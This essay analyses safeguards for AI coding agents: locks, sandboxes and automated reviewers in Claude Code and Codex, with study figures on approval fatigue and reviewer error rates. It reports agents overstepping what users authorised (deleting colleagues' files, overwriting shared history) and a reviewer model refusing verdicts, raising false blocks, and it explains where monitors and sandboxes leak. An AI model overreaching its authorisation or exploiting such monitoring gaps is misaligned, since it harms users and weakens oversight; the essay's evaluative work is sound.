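Government agencies generally want software makers to carry more of this burden. In secure-by-design guidance first published in 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners ask makers to ship products with the important protections already on. Many products come with a "hardening guide", which lists protections for customers to switch on. The agencies instead recommend a "loosening guide", which lists the protections customers may relax and explains the risk of each change.

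*Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and other agencies, applies the same idea to AI. Ideally, the most secure setting should be the only one. Where users need a choice, the default should protect them against common threats.

This is expert advice rather than a finding about how developers behave. The evidence from PyTorch and Android supports providing guides for loosening settings, because developers met cases that the safe default couldn't handle, and many got instructions from error messages, forums or other people's code. It gives less support to offering only one setting, because developers and library maintainers found ways to remove safe defaults that blocked legitimate work.

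### Locks

Browsers have used locks for years, but only for some errors. Akhawe and Felt explain that browsers show an error page with no way through when an attack is certain, and a warning people can bypass when a false alarm is possible. In 2013, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings allowed no bypass, compared with 1% of Firefox's. The difference came from Chrome's built-in list of sensitive sites, which Firefox largely lacked.

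Nobody can click through a locked error, so its clickthrough rate is zero by design and doesn't show whether the lock protected anyone. Someone blocked in Chrome could have opened the same page in Firefox, where they could often have bypassed the error.

In coding agents, administrators control many of the locks. Anthropic lets them fix one default mode for a whole organisation, turn off auto mode or forbid bypass mode. GitHub's enterprise settings also let them forbid bypassing approvals. These controls need to work together, because an administrator who turns off auto mode for safety but leaves bypass mode available may push developers who dislike prompts towards bypass mode, which is more dangerous.

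Some locks restrict only the agent. In auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A developer who still wants to do this can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add rules that hold even when a user asks for an exception. Locks that restrict only the agent give developers less reason to abandon the tool because they leave a way to finish legitimate work.

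The main objection to stricter locks is that developers will move to a tool without them. The evidence for this is thin. Some participants in the browser study by Sunshine and colleagues asked to switch browsers. Acar and colleagues excluded 26 of the 282 developers who had completed their study with valid answers, about one in eleven, because they hadn't used their assigned library. Neither group faced a lock, and the 26 developers' reasons are unknown. No published study seems to have followed developers after an employer locked a coding agent's settings.

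Suppose 25 of a company's 100 developers use bypass mode. An administrator blocks it, and ten of them start using a personal tool the company doesn't control. The company's logs now show no use of bypass mode. Even if the other 15 no longer add any risk, the lock reduces total risk only if the personal tool is less than 2.5 times as risky as bypass mode was. To find out whether the lock had helped, the company would have to learn what those ten developers were using instead.

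## Replacing approval prompts with sandboxes and automated reviewers

Toolmakers can also try to remove developers' reason for disabling a safeguard. If developers disable approval prompts because of frequent interruptions, more of them may keep a safeguard that interrupts less, which could protect more people even if it catches less. Suppose half of a tool's users keep a safeguard that stops 90% of dangerous actions, while nine in ten would keep a quieter one that stops 70%. If all users face equal danger, the first stops 45% of dangerous actions across all users and the second stops 63%.

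Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that "approval friction harms security" in OpenAI's Codex. They report that some users respond to frequent prompts by switching to Full Access, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. Others write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, "a sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always let Codex start a second copy of itself with no prompts and no sandbox.

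These observations show that people work around prompts, but not that they stop when they have a safeguard that interrupts them less. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many users stopped using the unprotected modes after getting an alternative.

### What a sandbox makes unnecessary

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) contrasts supervising what an agent does, as approval prompts do, with containing what it can do, as a sandbox does. Containment still limits the agent when nobody judges its action correctly.

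When a developer turns on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the operating system restricts the agent's shell commands and any programs they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, by default these commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. They also can't contact a new network domain without approval. Because the limits hold while a command runs, Claude Code can run one such as `npm test` without asking, even in Manual mode. It still prompts the developer in a few cases, such as before deleting critical folders.

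Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It doesn't say which users or what period the figure covers, and the figure doesn't measure accidents. The remaining prompts should more often concern something important, because harmless commands that stay inside the project no longer trigger prompts. Research on habituation suggests that developers would read the remaining ones more carefully, but nobody appears to have tested this with a sandbox.

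Other companies have made similar choices. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox without network access instead of "extremely granular" allow rules, so that agents could run commands with fewer interruptions. The code editor Zed sandboxes its agent's terminal commands and web requests by default.

Sandboxes are particularly useful when a prompt gives people too little information to make a decision, as in the earlier example of `make clean`. A sandbox would protect everything outside the project, but not the source code inside it, because the agent must be able to edit that code. By default, Zed also blocks writes to the folder where Git keeps the project's history, so a developer could at least recover whatever Git had saved.

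Network limits also leave a gap. Anthropic warns that an agent that can read data and reach the network can still leak that data. Blocking the network entirely would prevent this, but many programming tasks need network access.

### Why developers leave the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and turning it on can take some work. On macOS, it needs no extra software. On Linux, developers may have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a new security profile. Windows users have to run Claude Code inside a Linux environment. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, so a developer who has turned it on may not be protected. Administrators can set Claude Code to exit instead.

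Once the sandbox is running, the network causes most of the remaining friction. Agents download packages, look up documentation and contact databases, and each new domain can trigger another approval prompt. Developers can exempt tools that don't work inside the sandbox, but an exempted command has all the access the developer has. As exceptions accumulate, the sandbox can protect less and less, much as approval prompts do when developers save broad allow rules.

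Those allow rules can also weaken the sandbox directly. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and according to Anthropic's documentation, an existing allow rule for the command approves the retry. A developer who saved broad rules to escape prompts may therefore get less protection from the sandbox than expected.

Codex has its sandbox on by default, but this didn't end the interruptions. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have stopped the agent until someone answered, often for something as ordinary as a network request. These interruptions help explain why a developer might still choose Full Access, which also removes the sandbox's protection from the 9,280 actions that needed no approval.

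### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer answers approval requests in the developer's place. According to Anthropic's engineering post, Claude Code's auto mode allows many actions without review. These include reading and searching files, which can't change anything, and actions covered by narrow allow rules. Auto mode also allows edits to files inside the project, which developers can inspect and undo with version control. The reviewer judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

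The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. It checks each action against more than 20 rules, covering actions such as destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. It then assesses whether the user authorised the action. Under Anthropic's instructions, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

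Most actions get only a quick yes-or-no decision from a first pass that leans towards blocking. If the first pass flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons about it before deciding. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. Scripted runs stop at that point because there is no user to ask.

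Codex combines an automated reviewer with its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent keeps the same file and network limits, but the reviewer answers its requests to cross them instead of the user. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven denials, and the other three went to the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. These figures come from OpenAI's own staff, who say the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

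OpenAI notes that its automated reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it can't prevent an agent from ruining files the agent already has permission to edit.

### What the reviewer gets wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
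|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

By adding the second pass, Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for about one-twentieth as many false alarms. This tradeoff could be worthwhile if developers abandon safeguards that interrupt them, but that depends on how many would have turned off the stricter version, which Anthropic doesn't report.

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the reviewer to detect.

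In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a shared branch's history. Anthropic called the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action.

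### People and the reviewer on the same commands

Few people seem to check that carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command, the testers refused 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic gave its reviewer the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From the published totals it is possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
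|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. People like these testers would be a poor backup for the reviewer, because they refused only 5.2% of the commands it missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

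The testers' success rate fell as the session went on, while the reviewer's stayed the same, which gives the reviewer an advantage over someone who has already answered 50 prompts.

But the comparison includes only dangerous commands, so the 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The 0.4% from March comes from different data and an earlier version of the reviewer. Anthropic also doesn't say how many distinct commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the reviewer's result depends heavily on how it handled each one. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while real overreach is often less obvious.

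### Requests that don't say what is allowed

An independent test of subtler cases produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else, and the reviewer approved.

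| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On these tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of the reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart. The rates can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent had proposed. Claude Code's reviewer was also inconsistent. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, it approved 10 in one run and 16 in another.

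The test was hard because, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Nobody could have reliably inferred the rule from that text, but the developer who wrote the request would usually know whether "old files" included a colleague's. A person who read the approval prompt could therefore catch this kind of mistake more easily than an automated reviewer could, although Yang and colleagues didn't test people.

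They then added one sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or branches the agent could change. For the same recorded actions, the share of out-of-scope actions that the reviewers approved fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. The reviewers blocked only 2% to 3% of authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

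Using a stronger model didn't improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it seemed to cut the misses to one in 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict whenever an action reached the second pass. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, and on a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Writing the extra sentence takes a little effort once, at the start of a task, instead of repeatedly during it. That seems worthwhile for developers who dislike interruptions, although real developers would benefit less than Yang and colleagues did, because the researchers took their sentences from the answer key and a developer in a hurry will leave things out. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan, so the problem now affects many people who never chose a reviewer.

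### Harm in real sessions

Among the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it examined.

This is the only published comparison of the two modes in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those doing the riskiest work may have preferred manual approval. In March, Anthropic had advised that the reviewer did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have put more of the dangerous sessions in the manual group.

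The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged all ten in each mode, but flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to rule this out.

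Finally, a model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. If it misjudged consent in the same ways as the automated reviewer, it would have missed some of the harm the reviewer let through, making auto mode look safer than it was. Randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other would resolve much of this uncertainty, especially if people graded a sample of sessions without knowing which mode was used.

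### Rules that users write in advance

Developers could also make some decisions beforehand, so that neither they nor a model has to judge every action. Yan's study of a simulated assistant compared this approach with two others in 113 people. One group approved each action. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action.

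| Design | Overreaching actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than people in the automated-review group. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

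Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. Rules set to "never" blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 actions that the task required. It isn't clear why people with rules approved more at the prompts, since those prompts covered only the actions they had chosen to be asked about.

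Unlike Claude Code's automated review, Yan's referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the task needed. The 53.9% therefore measures people's decisions after the reviewing model had filtered the prompts, not the model's accuracy. In this short session, cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people catch more overreaching actions.

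A system could also predict what each user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various imagined situations. A model trained on their answers predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Judging shell commands is a different problem, and past approvals could be poor training data for a coding agent because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a developer approved every request without reading it, a system trained on those decisions would learn to approve everything.

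### Control over the reviewer

When a model takes over approvals, developers may not know what it has approved. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they tried often made users choose between many prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, a setting called "Needs approval" sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. In one test, the chatbot created an email draft this way. Users could stop the automatic approvals only by blocking the tool altogether.

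Codex made its reviewer more visible to users, with a setting that was off by default. But the reviewer applied to every tool in a session, so users couldn't approve actions on a production database manually, for example, and leave the rest to the reviewer. Michael and Roesner tested the agents in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since. Their findings also don't apply directly to Claude Code's auto mode, which users can switch on and off.

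Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals, which had different weaknesses. Twelve enforced their rules without leaving the decision to a model, which makes the outcome more predictable. Twelve, only some of them the same, reduced the work for users. No proposal had all three of predictable enforcement, low user effort and formally defined rules. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

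When Anthropic made auto mode the default, Simon Willison agreed that it was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but pointed out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison was more worried about prompt injection and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. However, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the reviewer adds.

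Willison would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. These limits don't depend on a reviewer recognising danger or a tired developer reading a prompt, but someone has to set them up and maintain them.
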